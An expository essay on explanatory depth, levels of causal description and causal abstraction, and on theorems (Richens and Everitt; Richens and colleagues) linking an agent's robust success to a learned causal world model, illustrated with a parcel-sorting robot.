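A generalisation can also be better by being less sensitive to background conditions. This seems puzzling, because continuing to hold when the background changes was supposed to show very little. Hitchcock and Woodward reply that in all the interesting cases, the better generalisation continues to hold because it includes a variable that its rival leaves out. They consider this perhaps the most fundamental way to deepen an explanation.

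Galileo's law has no variable for the planet. From Newton's laws one can derive, for falls that are short compared with the size of the planet,

t² = 2hr²/(GM),

where M is the planet's mass, r its radius and G the gravitational constant. A fall of 20 metres takes 2.0 seconds on Earth and 3.3 seconds on Mars. Galileo's law with its usual constant gives 2.0 seconds for both. Adding the words "on Earth" would prevent the mistake, but as Hitchcock and Woodward point out, the law would still provide no information about what happens elsewhere.

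The weak belt's motor has the same role in the parcel robot's task. Suppose a mechanic installs a cheaper motor, which lowers the belt's limit from 15 to 10 kg. Weights are spread evenly from 5 to 25 kg, so a quarter of all parcels weigh between 10 and 15 kg. Sensor errors aside, a robot with a fixed 15 kg rule sends all of these to the weak belt, where they cause jams. Its score drops from 100% to 75%.

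If the sensor also misreads 5% of parcels, the score after the change is 72.5%. The robot is right about 95% of the parcels outside the affected quarter, and about the 5% within it that the sensor wrongly reports as heavy. The colour rule also scores 72.5%, assuming that among light parcels colour is unrelated to exact weight. Changing the motor therefore doesn't distinguish the two rules, although painting the parcels does. Neither rule contains anything that corresponds to the limit.

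A robot that represents the limit can adapt if it gets the new value, which it might read from a gauge or the mechanic might type in. If it can detect jams, it could also find the value by experiment. Suppose it knows that the limit is a whole number of kilograms from 10 to 15. It can send a 13 kg parcel to the weak belt. If the belt jams, the limit is 10, 11 or 12 kg; otherwise it is 13, 14 or 15 kg. The robot then needs at most two more parcels to find the exact value.

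Representing the limit doesn't guarantee good results. If the gauge is stuck at 15 kg, the calculating robot makes the same mistakes as the fixed rule. It can even do worse than the fixed rule under the old conditions. With the old motor and a gauge that reads 1 kg too high, it misroutes the 5% of parcels between 15 and 16 kg, whereas a fixed 15 kg rule with an accurate scale makes no mistakes. Hitchcock and Woodward note a similar conflict in science, where a simple relation fitted to data is often more accurate within its own domain than a deeper theory.

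### When a test changes more than one thing

A test that changes several things at once may reveal little about any of them, and may not count as an intervention.

For example, a researcher might change brown boxes to white in the robot's camera images instead of painting the boxes. The editing software might also blur the edges of the box, remove its shadow or make it look larger. If the robot then picks a different belt, we can't be sure that colour was the reason. The edit breaks condition M2, because it can affect the robot's choice by a route that bypasses colour. Similarly, a robot trained on edited images might learn to respond to traces of the editing. When Liu and colleagues add distracting objects to training images, they vary the objects and their positions so that the edit doesn't become a cue. They also reject any edit that would change the target, the grasp it requires or the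 obstacles in the way, because the recorded action might then be wrong.

Sometimes an intervention affects the score directly. CALVIN, the simulator that Pakdamansavoji used, measures success by comparing the scene with its state when the instruction began, so moving a block can complete or spoil a task before the robot does anything. Pakdamansavoji therefore updates the block's recorded starting position and checks that the success result stays the same while the robot holds still.

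A change may also barely affect the agent's input. Several of the policies that Fei and colleagues tested performed almost as well under new lighting, but these policies also had a camera on the robot's wrist, whose close-up view changed much less than the main camera's. With the main view blacked out, three of them still succeeded 43 to 67% of the time. The policies might therefore have done well under new lighting only because much of their input hardly changed.

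Averages can also hide an effect. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026) compared 80 pairs of runs with and without a change in the camera's orientation. Four successes became failures and four failures became successes, so the success rate didn't change. Those eight different outcomes are evidence of a camera effect only if repeating a run without the change would rarely give a different result. To check this, Pakdamansavoji reran tasks with no change, and 283 of 293 runs were identical to the originals.

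### Which range is larger?

Even with clean tests, it may be impossible to say which of two agents has the wider range. The comparison is easy if one range contains the other, but one robot might cope with new motors and not with wet boxes, while another does the reverse. Woodward accepts that comparing ranges by containment gives only a partial ordering.

Woodward suggests that each field treats some changes as especially important. Physicists, for instance, expect fundamental laws to hold across changes of place or time, because they have found laws that do. At a parcel depot, the important changes are those that are likely to happen or would do serious damage, and a manager could learn a lot about them from maintenance records. How the two robots rank depends on such facts about the depot, so listing the changes each robot can handle is more informative than giving it a single grade for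 "robustness".

Range is also different from scope, which is the number of different things a generalisation applies to. Hitchcock and Woodward imagine joining Galileo's law to a law about gases. The combined law covers both falling objects and gases, but it is no better than Galileo's law alone at explaining why a ball took three seconds to fall. Similarly, a robot that can sort parcels, fold shirts and load a dishwasher has wide scope, but it may handle fewer changes to the conveyor belts than a robot that only sorts parcels. A benchmark with hundreds of tasks may reveal very little about an agent's range on any one of them.

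### An objection from relevance

Imbert (2013), in *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability*, argues that widening the range can make an explanation worse by bringing in facts that are irrelevant to what we want to explain. The main example is Kepler's law of areas, according to which the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

One explanation uses angular momentum. For a planet with mass m, position **r** relative to the sun and velocity **v**, the angular momentum is **L** = m**r** × **v**, and Newton's second law implies that

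d**L**/dt = **r** × **F**,

where **F** is the total force on the planet. The line sweeps out area at a rate of |**L**|/2m. Since gravity acts along the line to the sun, **r** × **F** is zero, **L** stays constant, and so does the rate. The same equations can be used to calculate how the rate would change if a sideways force acted on the planet.

The other explanation comes from Newton's geometry. Call the sun S, and suppose the planet moves from A to B in a short interval. Without any force, it would travel the same distance again in the next interval and reach a point c, and the triangles SAB and SBc would have equal areas. A pull towards the sun at B makes the planet arrive at C instead, and the shift from c to C is parallel to SB. Moving the tip of a triangle parallel to its base doesn't change its area, so SBC has the same area as SBc however strong the pull is.

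Each explanation answers questions that the other doesn't, so Woodward's measure can't rank them. Imbert thinks the geometrical one is better because it leaves out the strength of gravity, which is irrelevant to the law. On Imbert's measure, an explanation is deeper if it shows that the outcome would *still* have occurred in a wider range of circumstances. The two measures conflict because adding more physics usually lets us answer more questions about how the outcome would change, but also restricts the explanation to worlds where all of that physics is true.

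This is a good objection if the aim is to explain a particular fact. Suppose someone asks why a 7 kg parcel didn't jam the weak belt. "It was lighter than the limit of either motor" is a better answer than a calculation from the exact limit of the motor installed that day, because it also shows that the parcel would have been safe with the other motor. When grading an agent's explanations, we should check whether it can identify changes that would have made no difference, and give it less credit if it includes irrelevant details. But a robot has to choose a belt for every parcel, including those between 10 and 15 kg, for which the exact limit matters. Imbert agrees that Woodward's measure is better for explanations used for control, so the objection hardly affects how we should grade a policy.

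### Breadth and guidance

*Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) distinguishes two virtues of generalisations that philosophers often treat as one. A generalisation has more *breadth* than another if it holds in all the same background circumstances and in some others. It has more *guidance* if it states some of the conditions that the other needs but leaves out.

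If a gene makes people take risks, the claim "this gene causes bungee-jumping" is true only of people who can afford to bungee-jump and live near a suitable place. "This gene causes risk-taking" is broader, since it also covers people who drive recklessly instead. Causal claims can also differ in how well they guide decisions. "High cholesterol causes heart disease" and "high low-density cholesterol causes heart disease" hold in exactly the same cases, because only the low-density kind is harmful, but the second is more useful to a doctor deciding which patients are at risk.

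Blanchard and colleagues argue that Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth covers only guidance. For example, pregnancy and smoking can each block an artery in the lungs by causing a blood clot, so "clots cause blockages" is broader than "pregnancy causes blockages". But the first claim is about what would happen if clotting were different, and the second is about what would happen if pregnancy were different, so neither counts as deeper on Hitchcock and Woodward's account.

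The two virtues can conflict. Suppose a treatment usually cures people with one variant of a gene. Among people with a second variant, it cures some and harms others, and doctors can't predict which. "The treatment causes recovery" is broader, since it also covers the people with the second variant who recover. "The treatment causes recovery in people with the first variant" is safer to act on. Which claim is more useful depends on whether it is worse to miss a cure or to cause harm.

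The same conflict arises in grading agents. Suppose the depot uses the 15 kg motor on 80% of days and the 10 kg motor on the rest. One robot always applies the 15 kg rule. A more cautious robot first checks which motor is running, then applies the 15 kg rule if it is the stronger one and passes every parcel to a person if it is the weaker one. With accurate scales, out of every 1,000 parcels, the first robot causes 50 jams, while the cautious robot causes none but passes on 200 parcels. The cautious robot is the better choice if a jam is worse than having a person sort four parcels.

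A simple success rate can favour either robot. The cautious robot scores 100% and the other 95% if we count only the parcels that each sorts itself, but the cautious robot scores only 80% if we count every parcel passed to a person as a failure. On Hitchcock and Woodward's view, checking the motor wouldn't make the 15 kg rule any deeper, just as adding "on Earth" doesn't improve Galileo's law, because the robot still can't work out where parcels should go when the weaker motor is running. But it can recognise when its rule doesn't apply, which is valuable in itself and should be graded separately.

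## At what level of description must the agent get the causes right?

Suppose a parcel robot lifts each box by squeezing it between two rubber pads. To hold a box of mass m, each pad must press with a force of at least

F = mg / 2μ,

where g is 9.8 m/s² and μ, the coefficient of friction, measures how well the pads grip the surface. A 10 kg cardboard box with μ = 0.5 needs 98 newtons. If the supplier starts wrapping boxes in plastic and μ falls to 0.25, the same box needs 196. One robot might choose the right belt for every box and still drop the wrapped ones, because it always squeezes as if it were holding cardboard. Another might detect slipping and adjust its grip perfectly, but choose belts by colour. The first robot is right about objects and wrong about forces, and the second is the other way round.

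A claim about causal understanding therefore has to specify a level of description, which is how coarse or fine its variables are. Philosophers have argued for decades about what makes one level better than another. Their arguments are useful here, although most of them use pigeons as the example.

### Causes that fit their effects

The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red, and at nothing else. It sees a scarlet target and pecks. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet". Yablo's reason is that a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, which means specific enough to produce it and no more specific than that. As Woodward (2018) reports in *Explanatory autonomy*, Yablo counts a cause C as proportional to an effect E if two things are true:

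1. If something more general than C had been present without C, E would not have happened.
2. If C had been present without the specific form it actually took, E would still have happened.

"Scarlet" fails the first test because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson target, and "coloured" fails the second because the pigeon would have ignored a blue one. "Red" passes both. Similarly, if an 18 kg parcel jams the weak belt, "it weighed more than 15 kg" is proportional, while "it weighed 18 kg" is too specific and "more than 5 kg" is too general.

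Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree and doesn't think the scarlet explanation is false. A causal claim can go wrong by asserting a dependence that doesn't exist or by omitting one that does. The scarlet explanation omits the other shades of red. His 2018 version of the principle is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the claim that more fully represents what the effect depends on.

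This version permits coarse variables without requiring them. A variable with a separate value for every shade is as good as "red or not red" if it comes with a list of the shades that make the pigeon peck. Woodward's earlier version, from 2010, also required different values of the cause to go with different values of the effect. The philosophers Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober objected with a case in which Y depends on X, and Y is 6 both when X is 3 and when X is 22. They argued that it would be absurd to fault the claim that X = 3 caused Y = 6 because X = 22 would have done the same. Woodward accepts this objection. So a robot that registers weight in kilograms doesn't understand jams any less well than one that registers only "heavy" or "light".

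### When finer detail stops mattering

We can often ignore fine detail because of what Woodward calls *conditional irrelevance*. A finer variable Z is irrelevant to an effect E conditional on a coarser variable X if X and Z each make a difference to E, but once an intervention has fixed X, no change to Z compatible with that value of X makes any further difference. For example, a parcel's exact weight affects whether it jams the weak belt, but if the limit is 15 kg and we know that the parcel is over it, it doesn't matter whether the parcel weighs 17 or 23 kg.

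The relation holds, or nearly holds, in much of physics. Once we fix the temperature and volume of a gas, almost any arrangement of its molecules leads to the same large-scale behaviour. Woodward quotes the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who point out that without such relations we would have to model a bulldozer's quarks to model the bulldozer. The relation fails in other cases. For example, facts about neurons probably affect behaviour even after we fix someone's beliefs and desires, so Woodward expects the best explanations of behaviour to mix the two levels. Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn't physics matter more?*, likewise argues that the independence of higher-level facts from physics comes in degrees.

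Conditional irrelevance is relative to an effect. The difference between 17 and 23 kg doesn't matter for jams, but it affects how hard the robot must squeeze. Irrelevance can also depend on background conditions, so Woodward compares levels by their *stability* too, which is how well a relationship holds when those conditions change. A claim about the motor's limit is more stable than one about a fixed 15 kg.

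### Too much detail or too little

Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that interventionists can't justify our preference for moderately general explanations like "red", because they allow almost anything to be a variable. One such variable has only two values, scarlet and cyan. The pigeon pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so each value of the cause goes with exactly one value of the effect, and Woodward's 2010 principle gives no reason to prefer "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan". We can construct a variable like this for any event by pairing exactly what happened with one exact alternative.

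An obvious repair is to require that the variable cover all the possibilities, which favours "red or not red" over "scarlet or cyan" but also favours much less informative variables. Suppose the pigeon would also peck if someone fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. A variable that is "on" when any of these things happens or the target is red covers even more possibilities, but it tells us very little about why the pigeon pecked this time. Under the same requirement, ecologists who attribute a fall in rabbit numbers to a boom in foxes ought to cite "foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or influenza, or an earthquake" instead.

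Franklin-Hall argues that stability does not favour the more specific explanation. Each extra route to pecking does have background conditions of its own, since the pigeon needs light to see a red target but not to feel a tickle. But we can build these conditions into the variable, so that it is "on" in exactly the circumstances in which the pigeon would peck. No change in the background can then disrupt the relationship, but the resulting explanation is about as useful as saying that opium makes people sleepy because of its power to cause sleep.

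In 2010, Brad Weslake raised a related objection to interventionists who rank explanations by how many what-if questions they answer. He argued that they could never rank a higher-level explanation above the physical one, because if everything depends on physics, a complete physical account of a gas implicitly answers every what-if question that temperature and pressure can answer. Weslake thinks higher-level explanations are sometimes better because they would also apply in worlds with different physics. For example, the ideal gas law would hold in a world governed by Newton's laws as well as in our quantum one.

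### Which points survive

Woodward agrees with Franklin-Hall about the scarlet-or-cyan variable, which is one reason for the 2018 version of the principle. That variable leaves out every other colour, so "red or not red" is the better choice under the 2018 version. Woodward argues that the all-inclusive variable merges things we should keep separate. Two variables are distinct if logic allows every combination of their values. A target can be red whether or not someone tickles the pigeon, so colour and tickling are distinct variables, whereas scarlet and cyan are two values of one variable. Merging distinct variables loses information. A blindfold would stop the pigeon from responding to the red target but not to the tickling, and only a model with separate variables can represent this.

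In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) asks which interventions would have prevented the pecking. The red explanation implies that changing the colour to cyan would have done so, as the scarlet-or-cyan explanation does, and it also covers all the other colours. The all-inclusive explanation doesn't contain everything in the red one. It doesn't imply that changing the colour alone would have prevented the pecking, because it leaves open the possibility that the pigeon pecked because of a tickle. It also suggests preventing a tickle that never happened, which would have been useless. So covering more possibilities is a clear improvement only when the new ones are alternatives to the old, as crimson is to scarlet.

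Both replies work well against the all-inclusive variable, and they require only that some variables be logically distinct. But Franklin-Hall's more general point still holds, because interventionism doesn't specify which variables to use, and Woodward offers no general rule for when to merge them.

Blanchard also limits the preference for moderate generality to explanations of single events. If someone asks why pigeons peck in general, a list of all the causes is a good answer. A robot that handles thousands of parcels likewise needs to account for every common cause of jams, but it should keep them separate. If its only signal were an alarm that lights up when a parcel is overweight, the belt is torn or the power is failing, the robot could predict jams perfectly but couldn't determine whether to move the parcel or call a mechanic.

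Woodward replies to Weslake that an explanation has to show what the effect depends on, and that it isn't enough for the effect to follow in principle from some theory. In the mid-1950s, Richard Feynman said that he didn't understand superconductivity, although he had helped create the theory of electrons from which it presumably follows. The same standard makes sense for machines. If parcels arrive every ten seconds, a robot whose perfect physics simulator needs an hour per parcel doesn't track jams.

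Woodward doesn't see why imaginary worlds should matter either, since one of them might contain little men who push molecules around according to the gas law. But he concedes that physics includes all the information in the higher-level explanation, and claims only that the higher-level explanation is *no worse* when conditional irrelevance holds. So a weaker version of Weslake's objection still stands, because if we could have both explanations in full, interventionism would give us no reason to prefer the higher-level one.

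A calculation using two measures from *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation* (Gebharter and Eronen, 2023) supports this modest conclusion. Both measures start from the number of bits by which learning the value of a cause, after an intervention, reduces our uncertainty about the effect. Dividing this by the joint uncertainty of cause and effect gives proportionality, and dividing it by the uncertainty of the effect alone gives specificity, or how much control the cause provides. Suppose we sort parcels from 5 to 25 kg into twenty equally likely bands, ten of them over the limit. Our uncertainty about whether a parcel would jam the weak belt is then 1 bit, and our uncertainty about its band is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. The bands score 1/4.3, or 0.23, for proportionality, while "heavy or light" scores 1. Both score 1 for specificity, so the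 coarse variable is more proportional but provides no more control. Gebharter and Eronen conclude that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous.

### When a coarse model agrees with a fine one

For judging an agent, it matters less which level is best than whether a coarse model gives the right answers about interventions. Causal abstraction makes this exact. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, start with a detailed model, a coarse model and a function τ that turns each detailed state into a coarse one. For a gas, τ might turn the motions of the molecules into a temperature and a pressure. A second function, ω, matches each detailed intervention i with a coarse intervention ω(i). The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every intervention i in the permitted set,

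τ(P_fine under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

If we intervene in the detailed model and then coarsen the result, we must get the same probabilities as if we had coarsened the intervention first and then worked out its result in the coarse model.

Suppose each box contains two items, and the motor's limit is 15 kg. The detailed model has a variable for each item's weight, and the coarse model has only their total. If someone sets the weights to 12 and 5 kg, both models predict a jam, because the total is 17 kg. Weights of 3 and 14 kg give the same total and the same result. The total is enough to predict a jam because a kilogram counts equally wherever it is in the box.

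Rubenstein and colleagues place two further conditions on ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that the coarse model contains only interventions that can be carried out. And if we can get from one detailed intervention to another just by adding a step, the same must be true of their coarse counterparts. Suppose a box holds a 1 kg manual and an item of varying weight. Taking out the item sets the total weight to 1 kg, and taking out both sets it to 0. The second intervention just adds a step to the first, but their coarse counterparts, "total = 1" and "total = 0", contradict each other. The second condition therefore fails if the permitted set includes both interventions.

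*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) developed a series of stricter definitions, partly because exact transformations are arguably too flexible, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) explains. In a τ-abstraction, τ itself must determine which interventions match. A *strong* τ-abstraction must also permit every intervention on the coarse variables. In a *constructive* one, each coarse variable summarises its own separate group of detailed variables, and some detailed variables may be left out. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive, but *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) presents strong ones that are not. The constructive kind is the easiest to use, and researchers have applied it to neural networks, as in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021).

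### One total, two effects

Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some studies found that higher cholesterol increased the risk, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to treating total cholesterol as a single variable. It is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which is harmful, and high-density cholesterol, which on the view they report is protective.

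*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) reduces the example to one equation in which the two kinds have equal and opposite effects. If L is the low-density kind, H the high-density kind, N the other influences and D the risk of disease, we can write it as

D = L − H + N.

Suppose L is 3 and H is 1, so the total is 4. One diet raises L to 4 and another raises H to 2. Both raise the total to 5, but the first increases D by 1 and the second reduces it by 1. At the coarse level, both diets are the same intervention, "set the total to 5", so no coarse model can give both results. If a diet raised L by 1 in 70% of patients and H by 1 in the other 30%, the average change in D would be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which depends on the 70/30 split as much as on anything about cholesterol.

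The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines call such an intervention an *ambiguous manipulation*, because its effect depends on how someone carries it out. The same problem arises with Hitchcock and Woodward's gardener, who gives a plant a whole season's water on the last day, because the plant's growth depends on the watering schedule as well as the total amount of water.

Whether total cholesterol still counts as a cause depends on the definition. Woodward usually requires only that *some* intervention on X would change Y, and total cholesterol meets that condition. A stricter definition requires that, for at least one change in X, Y responds in the same way however someone makes the change. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition in the equation above. Woodward considers neither definition more correct, but the stricter one is more useful to anyone who plans to act on a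 causal claim.

### Heavy, light and the motor

"Heavy or light" can become ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the detailed model contains a parcel's weight and the motor's limit, while the coarse model contains only whether the parcel weighs more than 15 kg. The two models agree about the effect of every change in weight as long as the limit stays at 15 kg, but not once the limit can change. A 13 kg parcel is always "light", but it is safe with a limit of 15 kg and causes a jam with a limit of 12 kg, so no rule stated only in terms of "heavy" and "light" can be right in both cases.

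Even so, the robot doesn't need every available detail. The table robot has 126 entries, for weights from 5 to 25 kg and limits from 10 to 15 kg. But all weights up to 10 kg are safe with every motor, and all weights from 16 kg upwards jam every motor. The robot can treat each of these groups as a single value and keep 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 kg separate. The coarser table has seven weight classes and six limits, or 42 combinations, and still gives the right answer every time. If the depot later bought a motor with a limit of 8 kg, the robot would have to split the lowest class.

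The right level therefore depends on which interventions are considered. Rubenstein and colleagues note that their own examples would stop being exact if they permitted more interventions. They give no criterion for choosing among several exact transformations. Here, the tables with 126 and 42 entries are both adequate, and the choice between them can depend on memory use or convenience.

### Whose variables count?

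So far we have chosen the variables. A trained robot may use different ones, and some differences are harmless. Suppose a robot registers only a parcel's load fraction, its weight divided by the motor's limit, and avoids the weak belt whenever this exceeds 1. It would choose the right belt for every combination of weight and limit, but an evaluator who expected a separate signal for each might conclude that the robot had missed both.

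The robot is right about jams at the level of load fractions, but it can't answer questions about weight and motors separately. A load fraction of 1.2 could mean an 18 kg parcel on a 15 kg motor or a 12 kg parcel on a 10 kg motor. If a manager asks whether the parcel would be safe with a 15 kg motor, the answer is no in the first case and yes in the second, and the robot can't tell which case it is in.

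Other differences are real mistakes. A robot might judge weight by the strain on its shoulder joint, which is mgd, where d is the horizontal distance from the shoulder to the parcel. In training d is always 0.8 m, so a threshold of about 118 newton-metres perfectly separates parcels above and below 15 kg. If someone moves the pick-up point to 0.6 m, the same threshold corresponds to 20 kg. The robot sends every parcel between 15 and 20 kg to the weak belt, and its score falls from 100% to 75%. Strain is an ambiguous variable for predicting jams because adding weight and moving the parcel further away both increase it, but only the weight affects the belt.

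The evaluator may choose the effect that matters, in this case jams, and the interventions the robot must handle, so it is not enough for the robot to be right in its own terms. Within those limits, the robot may use any variables that give the right answers, but a translation between its variables and ours must hold under the same interventions. Translating the colour-rule robot's "brown" as "heavy" is correct for 95% of parcels in training, but for only half once a coin toss decides the colours. Evaluators should also choose the translation before the test, since otherwise they could keep adjusting it until the robot passed.

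Whether the robot uses our own variables matters more when people will act on what it tells them. Franklin-Hall discusses the philosopher John Campbell's proposal to prefer "control variables", meaning ones that we can manipulate. A packer can take something out of a box and a mechanic can replace a motor, so a robot that advises them needs to distinguish a parcel's weight from the motor's limit, even if it could sort parcels well without doing so.

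## Does robust success prove that an agent has a causal model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the *good regulator theorem* under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out, the theorem proves only that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. That response may be the same for every state, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, though people often cite it as proof of this. For example, if a depot's only goal were to avoid jams, a robot that put every parcel on the strong belt would be a perfect regulator without any information about weights or motors.

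Several newer theorems come closer to what people wanted from the old one. They concern agents that succeed under many interventions or at many goals. Each proof contains a method an outsider could use to reconstruct a model of the environment from such an agent's choices alone. Whether the agent then "has" the model depends on what "has" means, and the proofs assume a very large amount of success.

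### Success under every intervention

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) describe a task as a causal model with two special variables: the agent's decision, and a score that depends on the decision and the environment. An agent's *regret* is how far its expected score falls short of the best achievable one. They ask what follows if an agent's regret stays low under a very large set of interventions.

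The set includes local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores every other variable. Setting every parcel's weight to 10 kg is a local intervention, and so is adding 2 kg to every parcel. Adding 2 kg doesn't meet condition M1 of Woodward and Hitchcock's definition, because a parcel's weight still depends partly on who packed it. The set also includes mixtures, in which chance decides which intervention takes place, and cases where the agent loses some or all of its inputs.

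Their exact theorem has four main assumptions:

- The agent makes the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, and someone tells it which mixture is in force.
- Its decision doesn't alter any part of the environment that affects the score.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment. This excludes the depot that cares only about jams, where the strong belt is always the right choice.
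- The variables include all common causes, and the person reconstructing the model knows what the variables are and how the score depends on them.

Given these assumptions, the agent's policies determine, for "almost all" tasks, the complete causal model of everything that affects the score, directly or indirectly: which variables directly cause which, and with what probabilities. The exceptions require a coincidence, such as a variable that changes how widely the scores vary but leaves every average exactly the same. The agent's decisions can't reveal such a variable because it never affects which decision is best.

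A second theorem covers imperfect agents. If an agent's regret never exceeds some small amount δ, one can still reconstruct an approximate causal model. The errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that one can use a correct causal model to compute the best policy under any of these interventions, for any score that depends on the same variables. If the model is slightly wrong, the policy's regret grows in proportion to the model's errors.

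So low regret under all these interventions is equivalent to an approximately correct causal model, in the sense that one can compute either from the other. Richens and Everitt conclude that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean a learned causal model of the system. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had some treatment. To judge these patients' risks well without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases produce symptoms.

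### Finding the probabilities from a change of mind

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose the parcel robot scores 1 for choosing the right belt and 0 for the wrong one. The score depends directly on the belt and the weight, because if we made the jam a separate variable, the robot's decision would alter the environment. As before, 95% of supplier A's parcels are heavy and 5% of supplier B's are, but we don't know these figures. We take a robot that always makes the best decision and switch off its camera and weight sensor, so that its only input is what we tell it.

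We tell the robot that with probability q the next parcel comes from supplier A, and that otherwise someone has made the parcel light. The parcel is then heavy with probability 0.95q. The strong belt is better when 0.95q exceeds 0.5, so the robot switches from the weak belt to the strong one when q reaches about 0.526. We don't know the 0.95, but we can find it by asking about different values of q, seeing where the robot switches, and dividing 0.5 by that value.

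If we halve the range of possible switch points with each question, ten questions locate it to within 0.001. Richens and Everitt instead choose values of q at random and count how often the agent picks each option. Their general formula for the switch point is

q* = 1 / (1 − Δ/Δ′),

where Δ is the strong belt's average advantage over the weak belt under the intervention we are interested in, and Δ′ is its advantage under the comparison intervention. Here Δ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and Δ′ is −1, so q* is 1/1.9, or 0.526. Since the scoring rule gives us Δ′, the switch point tells us Δ.

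We can do the same for supplier B by telling the robot that the parcel comes from B with probability q and that otherwise someone has made it heavy. The robot switches to the weak belt when q reaches 0.526, so 95% of B's parcels are light. Since the share of light parcels differs between the suppliers, the supplier must affect the weight.

This procedure can distinguish causal models that fit the same records. In another depot, a broker might weigh finished parcels and pass most of the heavy ones to A for shipping and most of the light ones to B. The records would again show that 95% of A's parcels are heavy. But here the weight affects the supplier, so if we assigned a parcel to A ourselves, it would be heavy with probability only 0.5. The best robot for this depot would have no reason to prefer the strong belt at any value of q below 1.

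Once we know how weight depends on the supplier, we can work further back. Suppose that 80% of parcels on the day shift come from A. We tell the robot that with probability q the parcel arrives on the day shift, and that otherwise someone has made it light. It switches at 0.649, so a day-shift parcel is heavy with probability 0.5/0.649 = 0.77. If a share p of these parcels comes from A, then

0.95p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.77,

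which gives p = 0.8. To check whether the shift also affects weight directly, we fix the supplier as A and vary the shift. The switch point stays at 0.526, so it doesn't. Richens and Everitt's full proof works in this way from the direct causes of the score to their causes, with only one unknown probability at each step. All our questions are about which belt to use, yet the answers reveal how the shift affects the supplier.

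### What happens to box colour

The supplier also determines the colour of the box, but if the robot has no camera, nothing that affects the score depends on colour. Telling the robot about the colour would not change its best decision, so we learn nothing about colour from the procedure. The robot could be perfectly robust without knowing how suppliers choose colours.

If the robot normally has a working camera, the theorem covers colour. Colour can then affect the score through the robot's decision, so Richens and Everitt count it as upstream. This makes sense because a brown box is good evidence of a heavy parcel when the weight sensor is off, but only as long as A ships in brown. A robot that stays at its best after any change has to take into account why brown boxes are usually heavy.

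We can find this information with another switch point. We show the robot a brown box and tell it that the parcel came from A with probability q, and that otherwise someone made it light and painted the box brown. If A uses only brown boxes, the robot again switches at q = 0.526. If only 80% of A's boxes are brown, whatever their weight, a brown box is weaker evidence that the parcel came from A, so the robot switches at q = 0.581.

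### Robots that make mistakes

An imperfect robot may switch slightly too early or too late. In our first example, the expected scores of the two belts differ by |1.9q − 1|. A robot whose regret is at most 0.01 can choose the worse belt only when this difference is 0.01 or less, so it must switch at a value of q between 0.521 and 0.532. Our estimate of the share of A's parcels that are heavy would then be between 94.1% and 96.0%. With a regret of up to 0.05, the estimate could be between 90.5% and 100%, and we couldn't tell A from a supplier whose parcels are heavy 94% of the time.

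Richens and Everitt also tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to measure how errors in the reconstructed models depended on regret. The environments were tiny, so the simulations illustrate the theorem but don't show that the method would be practical for a robot in a depot.

### When actions change the environment

The assumption that the agent's decision doesn't alter the environment excludes most of what robots do. For example, a parcel that jams the weak belt also blocks the parcels behind it. Richens and Everitt expected their results to extend to such cases, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that they do. The paper also gives conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the full causal model and to work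 out the best policies for other agents in the same environment.

In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an earlier workshop version, Ceriscioli and Mohan list the inputs their method needs. In one example, a system controls a garden sprinkler. It observes the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it scores well if the grass is wet but loses points for using the sprinkler. The evaluator must already know how the grass responds to rain and to the sprinkler, and the method can then recover how rain depends on the month. So in this version the evaluator supplies the immediate effects of the agent's own action, which are probably what most people have in mind when they ask whether a robot understands what it is doing.

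### Success at many goals

Richens and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can reach any state from any other and always knows the current one, and that the probabilities of where each action leads are fixed. A *world model* is information from which one can predict the effects of actions or changes in the environment. In this setting, it is a set of estimates of those probabilities.

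A goal here is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. Suppose that pressing a reset button clears a jammed belt with probability 0.8. We ask a robot to press the button in 100 separate jams. With its first action, the robot must commit either to at most k successes or to more than k. The best robot chooses "more than k" when k is 79 or less and "at most k" when k is 80 or more, so we can infer from the switch that the button works about 80% of the time.

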